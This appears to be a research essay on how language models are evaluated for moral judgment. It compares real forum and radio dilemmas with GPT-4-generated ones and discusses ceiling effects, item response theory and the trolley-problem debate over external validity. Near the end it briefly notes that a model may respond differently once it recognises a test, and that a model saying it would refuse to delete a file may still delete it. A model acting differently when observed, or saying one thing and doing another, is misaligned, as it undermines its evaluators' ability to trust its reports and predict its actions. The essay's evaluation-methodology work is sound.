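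Two other results support this reading. Raising the temperature, which makes answers more varied, lowered Δ for every model tested. The researchers also gave the models a different sample of values with each prompt, weighted by how often people mention those values on that topic, and the average Δ fell to 0.08.

People and models also gave different reasons. The researchers sorted the values mentioned in these reasons into 60 kinds, such as honesty and privacy. Nine of the ten most mentioned values were the same for both groups, but the top ten made up 81.6 percent of the models' mentions and 35.2 percent of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3 percent of the models' mentions and 5.5 percent of people's.

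Some of that narrowness would arise in any comparison between ten models and a large crowd of commenters, who each put things their own way. The study uses only dilemmas taken from life, so it can't show whether models match people better on invented ones.

### A Danish radio programme

Of the studies that use natural cases, *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* (Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues, 2026) tests the newest models. Its 3,023 dilemmas come from *Sara og Monopolet*, a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually three guests, advises listeners who call or write in. In one dilemma, a listener's partner, Finn, still sees Pia, an ex-girlfriend he lent the deposit for a flat. When he says he went for a walk, he doesn't mention that Pia went along unless the listener asks.

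The models answered in their own words. Software then listed every solution that a model or the panel had raised, noted whether each was for or against it, and matched equivalent solutions. Suppose the panel raises eight solutions and a model raises six. Four match, and on three of those the two take the same side. Kostiuk and colleagues calculate two scores:

stated agreement = matches on the same side / all solutions raised = 3 / 14 = 0.21

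explicit agreement = matches on the same side / all matches = 3 / 4 = 0.75

If each solution has only one match, a stated agreement of 0.5 means complete agreement, since two identical lists of six solutions would score 6/12.

Mistral Small 3.2, a model with 24 billion parameters, agreed with the panels more than GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and three others did. Agreement was higher on subjects such as quarrels between neighbours and shared housing. Mistral's lead may partly reflect the length of its answers, because every suggestion the panel never raised lowers stated agreement. The ranking does not support the idea that larger models have solved everyday cases, but it is also weak evidence of which model gives better advice.

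### How GPT-4 wrote DailyDilemmas

*DailyDilemmas* instead generates its everyday cases. GPT-4 turned each starting action into a dilemma with a sentence of background, a "conflict point" (a condition that makes the choice hard), and a question that offers two actions. For the dinner guest, the conflict point is that the host worked hard on the dish. GPT-4 then wrote a story of about 80 words on the bad consequences of each action and listed who was involved and which values each action served.

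This produced more than 50,000 dilemmas. The researchers dropped values that appeared in fewer than 100 of them, sorted the dilemmas into 17 topics and sampled 80 from each, which gave 1,360.

One study tested whether its machine-written dilemmas resembled real life by taking 30 Reddit posts and using embeddings to find the three closest dilemmas for each. The researchers themselves judged about half of the 90 dilemmas similar to their posts, with moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.53). For five posts with close matches, they also compared the values GPT-4 had listed with the words in the top-level comments, and about 60 percent of the values appeared there.

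The check shows that GPT-4 can write about the kinds of quarrels people post on the forum. However, it matched each post to the nearest generated dilemma, so a set could pass even if many of its dilemmas resembled no post. The second comparison used only posts that had already matched well. The check didn't measure whether the generated versions were as hard to judge as the originals.

### Why the two scores can't be subtracted

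With forum posts on one side and generated dilemmas on the other, it is tempting to take a model's score on each and call the difference the effect of machine authorship. The studies don't measure the same thing:

| | What the model does | What researchers compare it with |
|---|---|---|
| *DailyDilemmas* | Chooses one of two actions | Nothing, since there is no right answer |
| Sachdeva and van Nuenen | Chooses one of five verdicts | The top comment's verdict |
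| *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* | Says "acceptable" or "unacceptable" | The share of people giving each verdict |
| Kostiuk and colleagues | Gives advice in its own words | The solutions a panel raised |

Instructions matter even when the story stays the same. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) gave GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen 2.5 72B forum posts under different instructions. Agreement between versions fell to 67.6 percent when the instructions asked for the explanation before the verdict, or when they were moved to the system message, a separate text that sets the model's task.

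Machine-written items and real cases also differ in length. The posts that Shaw and colleagues used averaged 2,158 characters, while a MoralChoice item gives one short sentence of context. A longer story has more facts to weigh and more details that can distract.

Ambiguity limits how high a model can score, as the earlier table of votes showed. Suppose a model matches a randomly chosen judge on 88 percent of generated items and 72 percent of posts. If the majority averages 97 percent of the votes on the generated items and 80 percent on the posts, the model has reached about nine tenths of the possible score on both, and the 16-point gap is not evidence that authorship matters. The choice of items can also determine how ambiguous a dataset is. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* uses about 324 dilemmas from each of five levels of agreement, so its average Δ depends on that mix and would fall if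 most of the dilemmas were clear.

### The faults of real cases

Cases from life aren't a neutral standard, because how people tell them, who judges them and where they appear can all affect a score.

A forum post gives one side of a quarrel. The post about Mum, for example, leaves out Paul's account of what the boiler meant to him. Models seem to give the narrator too much credit. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, models matched commenters well on the original posts when more than 90 percent of commenters supported the narrator, with a divergence of 0.12 (zero is a perfect match). The divergence was above 0.35 when more than 90 percent were against the narrator.

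Small additions can also shift blame. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had Gemini 2.5 Flash add single sentences to posts. Models blamed narrators more when the narrators admitted to having reacted this way before, and often when they insisted that they had done nothing wrong. People who post on forums often write such sentences.

The forum's verdicts also divide blame into fixed categories, which people don't always apply alike. When two annotators sorted models' free advice into the five categories, they agreed on 66 percent of the replies, compared with 89 percent when they only had to say whether the narrator was to blame. The official verdict is a single label, so a post whose readers were almost evenly split gets the same kind of label as one on which they all agreed. Readers may also upvote a comment because it is funny.

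The voters are self-selected Reddit users who read English and enjoy judging strangers, and they can see one another's verdicts before giving their own. Researchers then filter the posts again. Sachdeva and van Nuenen, for example, kept only posts with a score of at least 25. Radio material is filtered too. Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that editors may pick entertaining dilemmas and that guests may avoid controversial opinions on air.

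Finally, models may have read the posts and their verdicts during training. Sachdeva and van Nuenen chose posts from October 2022 to March 2023 because, as far as they knew, these were too recent to be in the models' training data. Those posts are not too recent for a model from 2026. It is harder to guarantee that newer posts were written by a person, because some people probably draft theirs with a chatbot. The Danish programme exists mainly as audio, so its cases are less likely to be in training data. But GPT-5 mini extracted the full dilemmas from the transcripts, so a model helped produce that text too.

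### Crossing author with content

A clean test would separately vary whether a person or a model writes the text and whether the events are real or made up. For the quarrel about Mum's care, that would require four texts.

| | Real events | Invented events |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes | The daughter describes her own quarrel | A volunteer makes up a family quarrel |
| A model writes | A model tells the daughter's quarrel from her notes | A model makes up a family quarrel |

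All the writers would get the same brief and length limit, and each could leave out any details, since choosing them is part of writing a scenario. The earlier restyling test holds the facts fixed, so it could then separate the effect of the wording from the effect of that choice. Researchers would collect the real quarrels privately, to keep them out of training data, and use many volunteers and several generators. A new panel of people would judge every text on the same question, and none of the texts would come from the models being evaluated.

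The score for each group of texts would be the model's agreement with the panel as a share of the best agreement possible. Suppose the results are:

| | Real events | Invented events |
|---|---|---|
| A person writes | 70 | 80 |
| A model writes | 76 | 92 |

Having a model write the text adds 6 points when the events are real (76 − 70) and 12 when they are invented (92 − 80), an average of 9. This would suggest that model writing makes items easier by a larger amount when the model also chooses the plot. Inventing the events adds 10 points when a person writes the text (80 − 70) and 16 when a model does (92 − 76), an average of 13. Comparing ordinary forum posts with ordinary generated dilemmas would show only the total difference of 22 points.

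If each text is scored as right or wrong and all are independent, the test would need about 80 texts per group to put the 9-point effect two standard errors from zero. Confirming the 6-point difference between real and invented events would take about 700 per group.

A search found no study of moral judgment that filled all four groups. Gill and colleagues covered part of the design by changing the author while keeping the passages and the kind of question the same, but the passages weren't about morality. For real moral cases, the nearest evidence is the before-and-after comparison in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*. After GPT-4o mini retold the posts, the models' divergence from a crowd that condemned the narrator fell from above 0.35 to 0.14, while their divergence from a supportive crowd stayed at 0.12. People who answered questions about the content gave the same answers for both versions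 86 to 92 percent of the time, so the retelling kept most of the story.

This fits the idea that a model's retelling makes real cases easier for models to judge as people do. However, the published examples of the retellings are in the third person, and GPT-4o mini also removed the forum's framing. Either change might matter more than who wrote the words. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the four models changed 24.3 percent of their verdicts when Gemini 2.5 Flash retold posts from a different point of view. When Gemini only removed a sentence, changed a trivial detail or added an irrelevant one, the models changed 7.5 percent, which is within the range of their ordinary inconsistency. The study didn't compare the verdicts with the forum's, so it can't show whether the retold posts were easier to judge. Having a person retell the same posts in the third person would show how much of the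 effect comes from machine writing.

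## When nearly every model scores near the top

If generated scenarios are easier than real cases, many current models will get nearly all of them right. A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too close to the maximum to reveal differences between models. A model that scores 97 percent can improve by only three points, and on a test of 200 items chance alone can move its score by almost that much.

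### Telling two models apart

Suppose two models each answer 200 items and get the shares p₁ and p₂ right. If their scores are independent, the usual statistic is

z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(p₁(1 − p₁)/200 + p₂(1 − p₂)/200)

Researchers usually treat a gap as real when z is above 1.96, because chance alone produces a gap that large, in either direction, only about one time in twenty.

| Scores | Items right | Standard error of the gap | z |
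|---|---|---|---|
| 97% and 99% | 194 and 198 | 1.4 points | 1.4 |
| 62% and 72% | 124 and 144 | 4.7 points | 2.1 |

The formula treats the two models as if each had taken its own random set of items. In practice they usually take the same ones, and items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for another. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends comparing the models item by item, which gives a smaller standard error when their results have a correlation r above zero:

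SE(gap) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2r · SE₁ · SE₂)

With r at 0.5, the z for 62 and 72 percent rises from 2.1 to 3.0.

Pairing helps much less when both models score near the top. When answers are simply right or wrong, a paired test uses only the items that exactly one model got right. If two models score 194 and 198 out of 200, the stronger model's best case is that its two errors are among the weaker model's six. That leaves four items, all in its favour, and four tosses of a fair coin all land the same way one time in eight. At the usual 0.05 threshold, only a perfect score would be significantly better than 194, and no score would be significantly better than 195.

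Asking each question several times and averaging the results also helps, since it can separate a model that always gets a question right from one that usually does. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a 164-question coding test on which models score about 50 percent. The smallest detectable gap is 11 points for unpaired scores, 8 for paired ones, and 2 to 4 when the researcher also averages over repeated answers.

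Generated items need one more correction because shared plots make a score less reliable, as in the earlier example of repeated stories. Miller shows how to adjust the standard error for groups of related questions. On DROP, a reading test that asks many questions about each passage, the adjusted standard error was three times the unadjusted one.

### Why an even chance is the most informative

Item response theory, a method from educational testing, estimates the ability of each test-taker and the properties of each item together. In the two-parameter version, a model with ability θ gets an item right with probability

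P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The difficulty b is the ability at which a model has an even chance of getting the item right. The discrimination a is how steeply that chance rises with ability around that point. If a is large, models just below the difficulty mostly fail and models just above it mostly succeed. If a is close to zero, strong and weak models do about equally well.

Take two models with abilities of 1 and 2, and set a to 1. On an item with a difficulty of −3, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, their chances of answering correctly are 98 and 99 percent. On an item with a difficulty of 1.5, they are 38 and 62 percent. Only the harder item is likely to show the difference in ability.

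The amount an item reveals about a model's ability is its information:

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of passing it. When the chance is 97 percent, the item gives about a ninth as much, so 200 such items reveal about as much as 23 even-chance items. Better-designed items can't make up for this because, according to *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), higher discrimination adds little information when an item's difficulty is far from the model's ability.

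Most moral items have two options, so a guess is right half the time. Adding a guessing rate of one half to the formula raises the most informative success rate to about 81 percent, still well short of 97.

Under the theory, a small gap in scores can also reflect a large gap in ability. If all items are equally hard, a is 1 and no model guesses, scores of 97 and 99 percent imply abilities about 1.1 apart, while scores of 62 and 72 percent imply a gap of less than 0.5. If the items were hard enough that the model with 97 percent scored only 62, the model with 99 percent would score about 83.

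### What happens to the ranking

Suppose two models differ in ability by 0.5 and answer independently. On 200 items with a difficulty halfway between their abilities, they would average about 44 and 56 percent, and the weaker model would score higher in fewer than one test in a hundred. On 200 items whose difficulty is 4 below the weaker model's ability, they would average 98.2 and 98.9 percent, and the weaker model would score higher about one time in five and tie about one time in seven. If ten models this close together were ranked on such easy items, much of the ranking would be luck.

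Wrong reference answers make this worse. If 3 of the 200 are wrong, a model that judges every case correctly scores 98.5 percent, and a model that shares the generator's mistakes scores 100. (Rankings can also change far from the ceiling, as they did on one of the reading tests that Gill and colleagues rebuilt.)

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Benchmarks?*, applied a version of item response theory to 12 models and 11 benchmarks, none of them about morality. The hardest items rarely had a difficulty above 1.0, while the best models, such as DeepSeek-V3, had abilities well above 3.0. At a discrimination of 1, a model with an ability of 3 would get an item of difficulty 1 right 88 percent of the time.

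Twelve models is a small sample for estimating an item's properties, and most studies of moral judgment test fewer. An item that every model gets right could be slightly or extremely easy, and we can't tell which from the answers alone. A raw failure rate can't substitute for difficulty either, because difficulty depends on both how many models fail and how capable those models are (*Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, 2026).

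### Moral tests on which models bunch together

The clearest case is *Moral Stories*, a dataset written by crowd workers. *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (Huang, Kwak and An, 2026) reports that six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5, all scored 100 percent on 100 *Moral Stories* items. The paper calls the dataset "trivially easy" for language models because its design embeds the answer in the scenario.

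A model that answers 100 out of 100 items correctly could still have a true error rate of almost 3 percent. On a later run of 400 items with a different prompt, GPT-5 scored 98.8 percent, Llama 3.3 70B scored 74.8 and Qwen 2.5 72B scored 49.9. So one group of models can score near the top of a test while another does not. But Qwen's score is what guessing would give, and on items this plain, that probably means there was a problem with the prompt or the scoring.

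Small models also score near the top when the items are simple enough. On the paired phrases that Liga and colleagues used, the typical model preferred the better version in 97 to 100 percent of pairs, depending on the kind of pair. Scherrer and colleagues found that most models chose the sensible action on the clear-cut half of MoralChoice, where a model wrote the items.

*ProMoral-Bench* (Thomas, Shiromani and colleagues, 2026) tested four models from 2025 on short cases from ETHICS and Reddit dilemmas from *Scruples*, using ten kinds of prompt. The table shows each model's accuracy with its best prompt.

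| Model | ETHICS | *Scruples* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 96% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 92% | 59% |

GPT-4.1 scores highest on ETHICS, and Claude scores highest on *Scruples*. Picking the best of ten prompts raises every figure a little. The columns aren't directly comparable because the *Scruples* task has five possible verdicts and ETHICS has two.

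People wrote all these items except those in MoralChoice, so ceiling effects also occur in human-written tests, though models will reach the ceiling sooner if a generator writes easier items.

### Easy items, real mastery or coarse scoring

A set of near-perfect scores has at least three possible causes, and each calls for a different check.

| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
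|---|---|---|
| The items are easy | Give the models harder items that need the same skill | The scores spread out |
| The models have mastered the skill | Give them the harder items, and copies edited so that the answer changes | The scores stay high |
| The scoring is too coarse | Grade the same answers in more detail | Answers with the same mark turn out to differ in quality |

Thomas and colleagues made 200 pairs, each an ETHICS item and a copy with a small change, such as a negation or a swap of who did what. In half the pairs, the change reversed the right answer. With each of the three prompts that held up best, GPT-4.1 lost only about two points on the edited items. The older classifier in Fitzgerald's project had dropped to about 52 percent on similar edits. This suggests that GPT-4.1 responds to the facts in these short cases and has largely mastered them. But it scored 60 percent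 on the forum posts, so nobody should call this skill "moral judgment" in general.

Sometimes models need better prompts, rather than harder items, to show their skill. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even some smaller models do well on the abilities involved in moral reasoning when researchers elicit them properly. If so, sceptical studies may have underestimated models, and some scores near the top would reflect real skill.

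Coarse scoring is common in this field. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the ethical competence of language models. All but one scored the models' verdicts, and 52 compared verdicts with some reference standard. Only 33 asked for justifications. When only verdicts are scored, two models that answer "wrong" get the same mark, even if one noticed that David can't afford the bill and the other disliked his tone.

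Scoring the reasoning doesn't solve the problem if the grader is too lenient. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4o mini rate each step of the six models' reasoning from 0 to 100. Every model averaged above 80, even though the same models matched only about 31 percent of the labels on Social-Chem-101. The prompt asked how moral each step was, not whether it was correct. The 13 models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* overwhelmingly used the language of the highest stages on a scale of moral development, whatever their size, and some gave reasons that didn't fit the action they chose.

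A more detailed rubric can reveal differences again. In *MoReBench* (2025), the answers of leading reasoning models met 85.1 percent of the criteria about avoiding harmful outcomes but only 64.9 percent of those about the logic of moral reasoning. The uniformly high stability scores on MORPH-1K need a similar check, since Kilov and colleagues acknowledge that such tests detect failures more reliably than they certify success.

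Poor scoring can also hide a ceiling. On 100 short ETHICS cases, Huang's six models scored between 67 and 84 percent, well below the figures from Thomas and colleagues for the same kind of item. Most errors were clear verdicts that disagreed with the label, but the keyword matching couldn't score some answers, such as "morally questionable".

### When people divide evenly

Items on which people disagree have the opposite problem, because they limit how high even an ideal model can score, as the earlier table of votes showed. If 55 percent of the public favours one option and the reference answer is the majority verdict of five people, a model that always knew the public's majority view would score 59 percent, and a model that guessed would score 50 percent. On 100 such items, the z for that gap is only about 1.3.

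In item response theory, these items have low discrimination, and researchers learn as little about models from them as from very easy items. If they make up half of a test and nearly everyone agrees on the other half, the best achievable score is about 80 percent. Models scoring 78 would then be near the ceiling, although their scores seem to leave plenty of room for improvement.

Small panels often agree by chance, so a cap estimated from a few votes is usually too high. *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) addresses this bias for emotion labels, and moral verdicts from small panels have the same problem.

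Low scores can come from the labels, as they do in hate speech detection. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examines posts on which annotators disagreed about whether the text was hateful or merely offensive. The researchers trained one model on the majority labels, one on the full spread of votes and one to predict each annotator's label separately. None of the three models recovered accuracy on these posts. Nearly three quarters of the pairs of annotators who chose different labels had highlighted substantially overlapping words, so they probably had different thresholds for what counts as hateful and were not misreading the post.

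A researcher can check whether the labels explain a low score on moral items by sorting the items by how the votes split. If a model does well where people nearly all agree and badly where they are almost evenly split, the labels explain much of the shortfall. If it also fails where 29 of 30 people agree, the model is probably at fault. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* found the first pattern on forum posts, so some of the missing 34 to 41 points on *Scruples* may not be the models' errors. Scoring a second panel of people against the first panel's verdicts would show how many.

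### When a ceiling does no harm

Some tests check whether a model meets a minimum standard. A developer who wants to know whether a chatbot ever recommends hitting a pedestrian should hope for a perfect score, and it doesn't matter that the test can't rank chatbots. Such a test also makes it easy to see when a model gets worse. On 200 items, a drop from 99 percent to 91 percent between versions gives a z-score of 3.7.

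Near-perfect scores are also a useful baseline for experiments. Shaw and colleagues put emotional passages before clear-cut scenarios. Models nearly always chose sensibly without the passages, so a large drop in sensible choices was easy to interpret.

For a safety check, the relevant number is the highest failure rate consistent with the results. If a model passes all n independent items, the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate is roughly 3/n. A model that passes all 200 items could still fail about 1.5 percent of the time, and ruling out a 1 percent failure rate takes about 300 items. When another model grades the answers, its mistakes add uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a method by Feng and colleagues for correcting this.

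A perfect score is weaker evidence when a test repeats plots. If its 300 items are 30 plots in ten versions each, and a model treats all versions of a plot alike, a perfect score rules out only failure rates above about 10 percent.

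## What the dispute over trolley problems shows

A test can have varied plots, sound labels and room for higher scores and still be a poor guide to moral judgment outside the test. Psychologists were debating this, mostly using trolley problems, long before anyone tested a chatbot.

A sacrificial dilemma is a short scenario in which the only way to save a group of people is to harm one person or a smaller group. One example is the standard trolley problem, which psychologists call the switch case. A bystander can save five people from a trolley only by flipping a switch that sends it down a track where it will kill one person. In the footbridge case, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path. Most people approve of flipping the switch and disapprove of pushing the man, although both acts kill one person to save five.

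Philosophers wrote these cases to argue about principles. Foot compared her tram driver with someone who kills an unwilling organ donor to save five patients, and asked what could make the first act permissible and the second not. Psychologists borrowed the cases to study how people reach moral verdicts. According to the dual-process theory of the psychologist Joshua Greene and his colleagues, people weigh harms and benefits in both cases, but pushing the man also sets off a strong emotional response against doing harm. Researchers usually call accepting the sacrifice utilitarian, after the theory that the best act is the one with the best total outcome, and refusing it deontological, after theories on which some acts are wrong even when they lead to a better outcome.

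### Resembling life and working like life

External validity is how well a study's results generalise to other situations and help explain them. *Revisiting External Validity* (Bauman, McGraw and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three kinds of realism that support it. A study has experimental realism if participants take it seriously, mundane realism if its events resemble those of everyday life, and psychological realism if it engages the same mental processes as the real situation.

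A study can have mundane realism without psychological realism, or the reverse. Maria's story describes events that happen in many families, but someone reading it in a survey feels none of the guilt or exhaustion that would affect a real decision. Memorising a list of random digits resembles very little in daily life, but may use the same short-term memory as dialling a phone number.

Bauman and colleagues counted 65 original studies from 2000 to 2012 that used trolley problems. They argue that these cases are weak on all three kinds of realism, and support each point with a small study of their own.

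Bauman and colleagues argue that trolley problems lack seriousness because people find them funny. They had 84 psychology students each read one of the two cases. Of those who read the footbridge case, 63 percent found at least a little humour in it, compared with 33 percent for the switch case. People tend to treat funny situations as removed from real concerns, so an amused participant may not be engaging with the deaths at all. Bauman and colleagues do not report whether the amused students gave different verdicts, so any effect on the results is conjecture.

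They also argue that most people never face anything like a trolley problem. In one survey, 223 online participants rated the realism of the footbridge case 3.5 on a seven-point scale, the switch case 3.9 and the Heinz dilemma 4.8. Short scenarios about gay marriage and abortion scored 6.4 and 6.5, but those ask what people should be allowed to do, so Heinz is the fairer comparison. Doubts about a scenario can also affect people's answers. In a 2009 study by Greene and his colleagues, participants' doubts about whether the act would work influenced their choices, even after the researchers excluded everyone who said they couldn't take the scenario seriously.

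The most serious criticism is that trolley problems don't engage ordinary moral psychology. People are usually uncomfortable around those who disagree with them on a moral question. Bauman and colleagues asked 48 people how far their trolley verdicts reflected their moral convictions, and how they would feel if someone with the opposite view were, for example, their friend or their children's teacher. Stronger convictions were associated with more discomfort only among the minority who found the cases relatively realistic. This evidence is weak because the sample was small, the realism scale included questions about humour, and people who find trolley stories believable may differ from others in many ways.

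Bauman and colleagues object to the fanciful settings of dilemmas, not to dilemmas themselves. They suggest putting the same trade-offs into decisions about layoffs, product safety or scarce medical resources.

### One mouse or five

In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested whether answers to hypothetical dilemmas predict what people do. Students rated ten trolley-style dilemmas online. One or two weeks later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages connected to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse. An experimenter told each student that the five mice would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered a shock. Another 83 students rated the same ten dilemmas, then read a description of the mouse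 experiment and said whether they would press the button.

In the laboratory, 16 percent of the students left the five mice to be shocked, compared with 34 percent of those who imagined the situation. Students' answers to the ten dilemmas also predicted the imagined choice better than the real one. The more a student approved of sacrifice in the dilemmas, the more likely they were to say they would press the button (an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 means no relationship). For the students who faced real mice, the odds ratio was 1.35, which was not significantly different from 1. However, students who approved of sacrifice felt less doubt and discomfort about their real decision.

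Many students may have suspected a trick. On average, they thought there was a 55 percent chance that no shock would come. Most still felt very uncomfortable, though, and accounting for their suspicion did not change the results. The delay may also matter because one group answered the mouse question after the ten dilemmas, while the other had a week or two in between, which alone could weaken the link between the two sets of answers.

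Several researchers criticized the study in 2019. In *Comparing the Effects of Hypothetical Moral Preferences on Real-Life and Hypothetical Behavior*, Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. When they compared the relationships in the two groups directly, the difference was not significant (p = 0.32). The study had only a 46 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized difference. In their reply, *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?*, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted that the study was too small for this comparison, but maintained that the laboratory group was large enough to reveal a relationship as strong as the one in the hypothetical group.

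Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, objected to the scoring. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other to measure each student's preference. The difference predicted the real choices with an odds ratio of 1.56 (p = 0.077), and a Bayesian analysis favoured neither a relationship nor its absence. Bostyn and Roets replied that the subtraction assumes the two ratings vary equally, which they did not.

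The size of the gap between imagined and real choices is therefore better supported than the claim that dilemmas fail to predict behaviour. Even the direction of the gap depends on the harm involved. People were more willing to sacrifice a mouse than they had predicted, but less willing to make a child lose a meal. Colman, Gold and Pulford's *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems* describes their earlier experiment, in which participants could save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal by making another child lose one. Among British participants, 91 percent said they would do it, and 80 percent of those with a real choice did. The gap was larger among Chinese participants, at 73 against 49 percent.

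Colman and colleagues also note that "Would you press the button?" doesn't ask for a moral judgment. A person can think an act is wrong and correctly predict that they would do it.

### Does sacrificing one show concern for the many?

Even if answers to dilemmas did predict behaviour, researchers might be wrong about what the answers mean. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), the philosopher Guy Kahane argues that people who accept the sacrifice are mostly weighing ordinary moral reasons, and that their answers lack essential features of a utilitarian outlook. A utilitarian counts everyone's welfare equally and so should care about distant strangers. *'Utilitarian' judgments in sacrificial moral dilemmas do not reflect impartial concern* (Kahane, Everett and colleagues, 2015) reports a separate set of studies, which found no association between accepting sacrifice and favouring self-sacrifice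 or help for distant people in need. Other researchers had already linked accepting the sacrifice to psychopathic traits. Someone might push the man off the bridge because they care about the five, or because pushing him doesn't trouble them.

The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale avoids this confusion by measuring willingness to harm and impartial concern separately. On a trolley problem alone, most of the models Marraffini and colleagues tested would have appeared to give little weight to the greater good.

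Conway, Goldstein-Greenwood and colleagues (2018) answered Kahane in *Sacrificial utilitarian judgments do reflect concern for the greater good*. They used process dissociation, a method that adds cases in which the harm does too little good to be worth it. Let A be how often someone rejects harm in those cases, and B how often they reject harm that would save more people. Two quantities follow:

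U = A − B

D = B / (1 − U)

U estimates sensitivity to outcomes, and D estimates reluctance to do harm whatever the outcome. Here are two invented people:

| | Rejects harm not worth doing (A) | Rejects harm that saves more (B) | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 90% | 60% | 0.30 | 0.86 |
| Sam | 50% | 40% | 0.10 | 0.44 |

Sam accepts the sacrifice in 60 percent of the standard dilemmas and Ruth in 40 percent, so the usual scoring rates Sam as more utilitarian. The extra cases show that Sam is more willing to do harm in general and pays less attention to what the harm achieves. The standard dilemmas alone could not have shown this.

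Both sides can therefore agree that people can reach the same verdict from different motives. An online debate between Conway and Kahane, *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, compares this with people who choose the same house for different reasons. One way to learn more is to ask people to explain their choices. In *Beyond Hypotheticals*, 438 participants had to choose between letting two people receive a painful electric shock and redirecting it to a third person, and then explained their decision.

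### In defence of artificial cases

Plunkett and Greene agree that hypothetical judgments can't replace the study of real decisions, but they say that critics misunderstand what trolley problems are for. They are interested in the contrast between people's judgments about the switch and footbridge cases, which would need explaining even if everyone gave the same pair of answers. They compare the dilemmas to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. The illusion helps explain how vision works, even though it isn't expected to predict who needs glasses.

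Laboratory sciences routinely work this way. A chemist purifies a substance to find out what it does on its own, though it rarely occurs pure in nature. In 1983 the psychologist Douglas Mook defended artificial experiments on similar grounds. A theory tested in an experiment has to apply outside the laboratory, but the experimental setting does not have to resemble anything outside it.

The dual-process theory has passed some tests of this kind. It predicts that people with weak emotional responses to harm will more often approve of pushing the man. Plunkett and Greene cite studies that found this in patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex and in people with psychopathic traits.

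Others defend the dilemmas because they reveal how people judge one another. In *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) point out that few of us will ever decide who lives, but we all judge people who do, such as health economists who put a price on treatment.

Bauman and colleagues accept Mook's point, but note that he also required an experiment to engage the process under study. Geneticists can learn about humans from fruit flies because DNA works much the same way in both, but fruit flies would be useless for studying bones. The dispute is therefore about whether trolley problems engage the processes behind everyday moral judgment, and results from the dilemmas alone can't settle that. Defenders also can't assume that strange cases draw out unrehearsed answers, because 64 percent of the 70 psychology students Bauman and colleagues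 asked already recognised the switch problem.

### What carries over to language models

The defence of artificial cases applies to only some studies of language models. Two copies of Maria's story that differ only in whether David is rich can show that money affects a model's verdict, but not that the model gives sound advice about family care. Trolley problems became controversial largely because researchers moved from claims about what changes a verdict to claims about moral judgment in general.

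A language model can raise a vignette's mundane realism by adding details such as a cat, a postcode or bad weather. But if the important facts still stand out, the story doesn't test moral sensitivity.

Different items built on the same template can't support a broad claim. Bauman and colleagues make this point about using several sacrificial dilemmas together. In *Rethinking Human Morality in Real-Life Social Contexts*, Vives and Caspar (2025) use Milgram's obedience experiments to warn against building sweeping theories on a single experimental setup. A thousand generated dilemmas that all end in a choice between Action A and Action B are close to a single setup for this purpose.

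The experiment with the mice suggests also checking whether models' scores on vignettes predict their actions. A researcher could score several models, then put each one in a situation where it acts, for instance as an agent that handles a customer's account. The sample size would be the number of models, however many items each one answered. With 15 models, only a correlation of about 0.5 or more would be statistically significant, so a study of that size could easily repeat the problem that Evans and Brandt found.

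### Where the comparison fails

Reading about a trolley is very different from standing at the switch. For a chatbot that gives advice, the difference can almost disappear, because it receives text from a user and replies with text. A researcher who gives it a real user's message in the usual format has put it in the situation that the test is meant to represent. Psychologists use imaginary trolleys partly because no ethics board would allow real ones, but researchers can test chatbots on real messages about family quarrels if they have permission to use them. The difference remains for models that act through software, because a model that says it would refuse to delete a file may still delete it when asked.

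The evidence about laughter doesn't transfer to language models. A person may joke through the footbridge case or lose interest by the tenth dilemma, but a researcher can give a model each dilemma in a fresh conversation, so no mood or fatigue carries over. The nearest equivalent to a participant who doesn't take the study seriously is a model that responds differently because it has recognised a test. Whether it recognises the test depends on what the prompt reveals, which a researcher can vary directly.

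The biggest difference is in what researchers are trying to establish. Greene had a theory about how people reach verdicts, and he could use it to make predictions about patients he had not yet studied. Most moral tests of language models are not based on a theory of how the model reaches its answer. Researchers use them to test claims about how the model will behave when people use it, and Mook's defence does not cover such claims. The study by Liga and colleagues is an exception, because they removed components from models to see which ones changed a verdict, much as psychologists compare patients with different brain injuries. Bare phrases such as "comforting a crying child" were suitable for that purpose, but they would be a poor way to decide whether the daughter on the forum should take the model's advice.

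## From test scores to claims about moral competence

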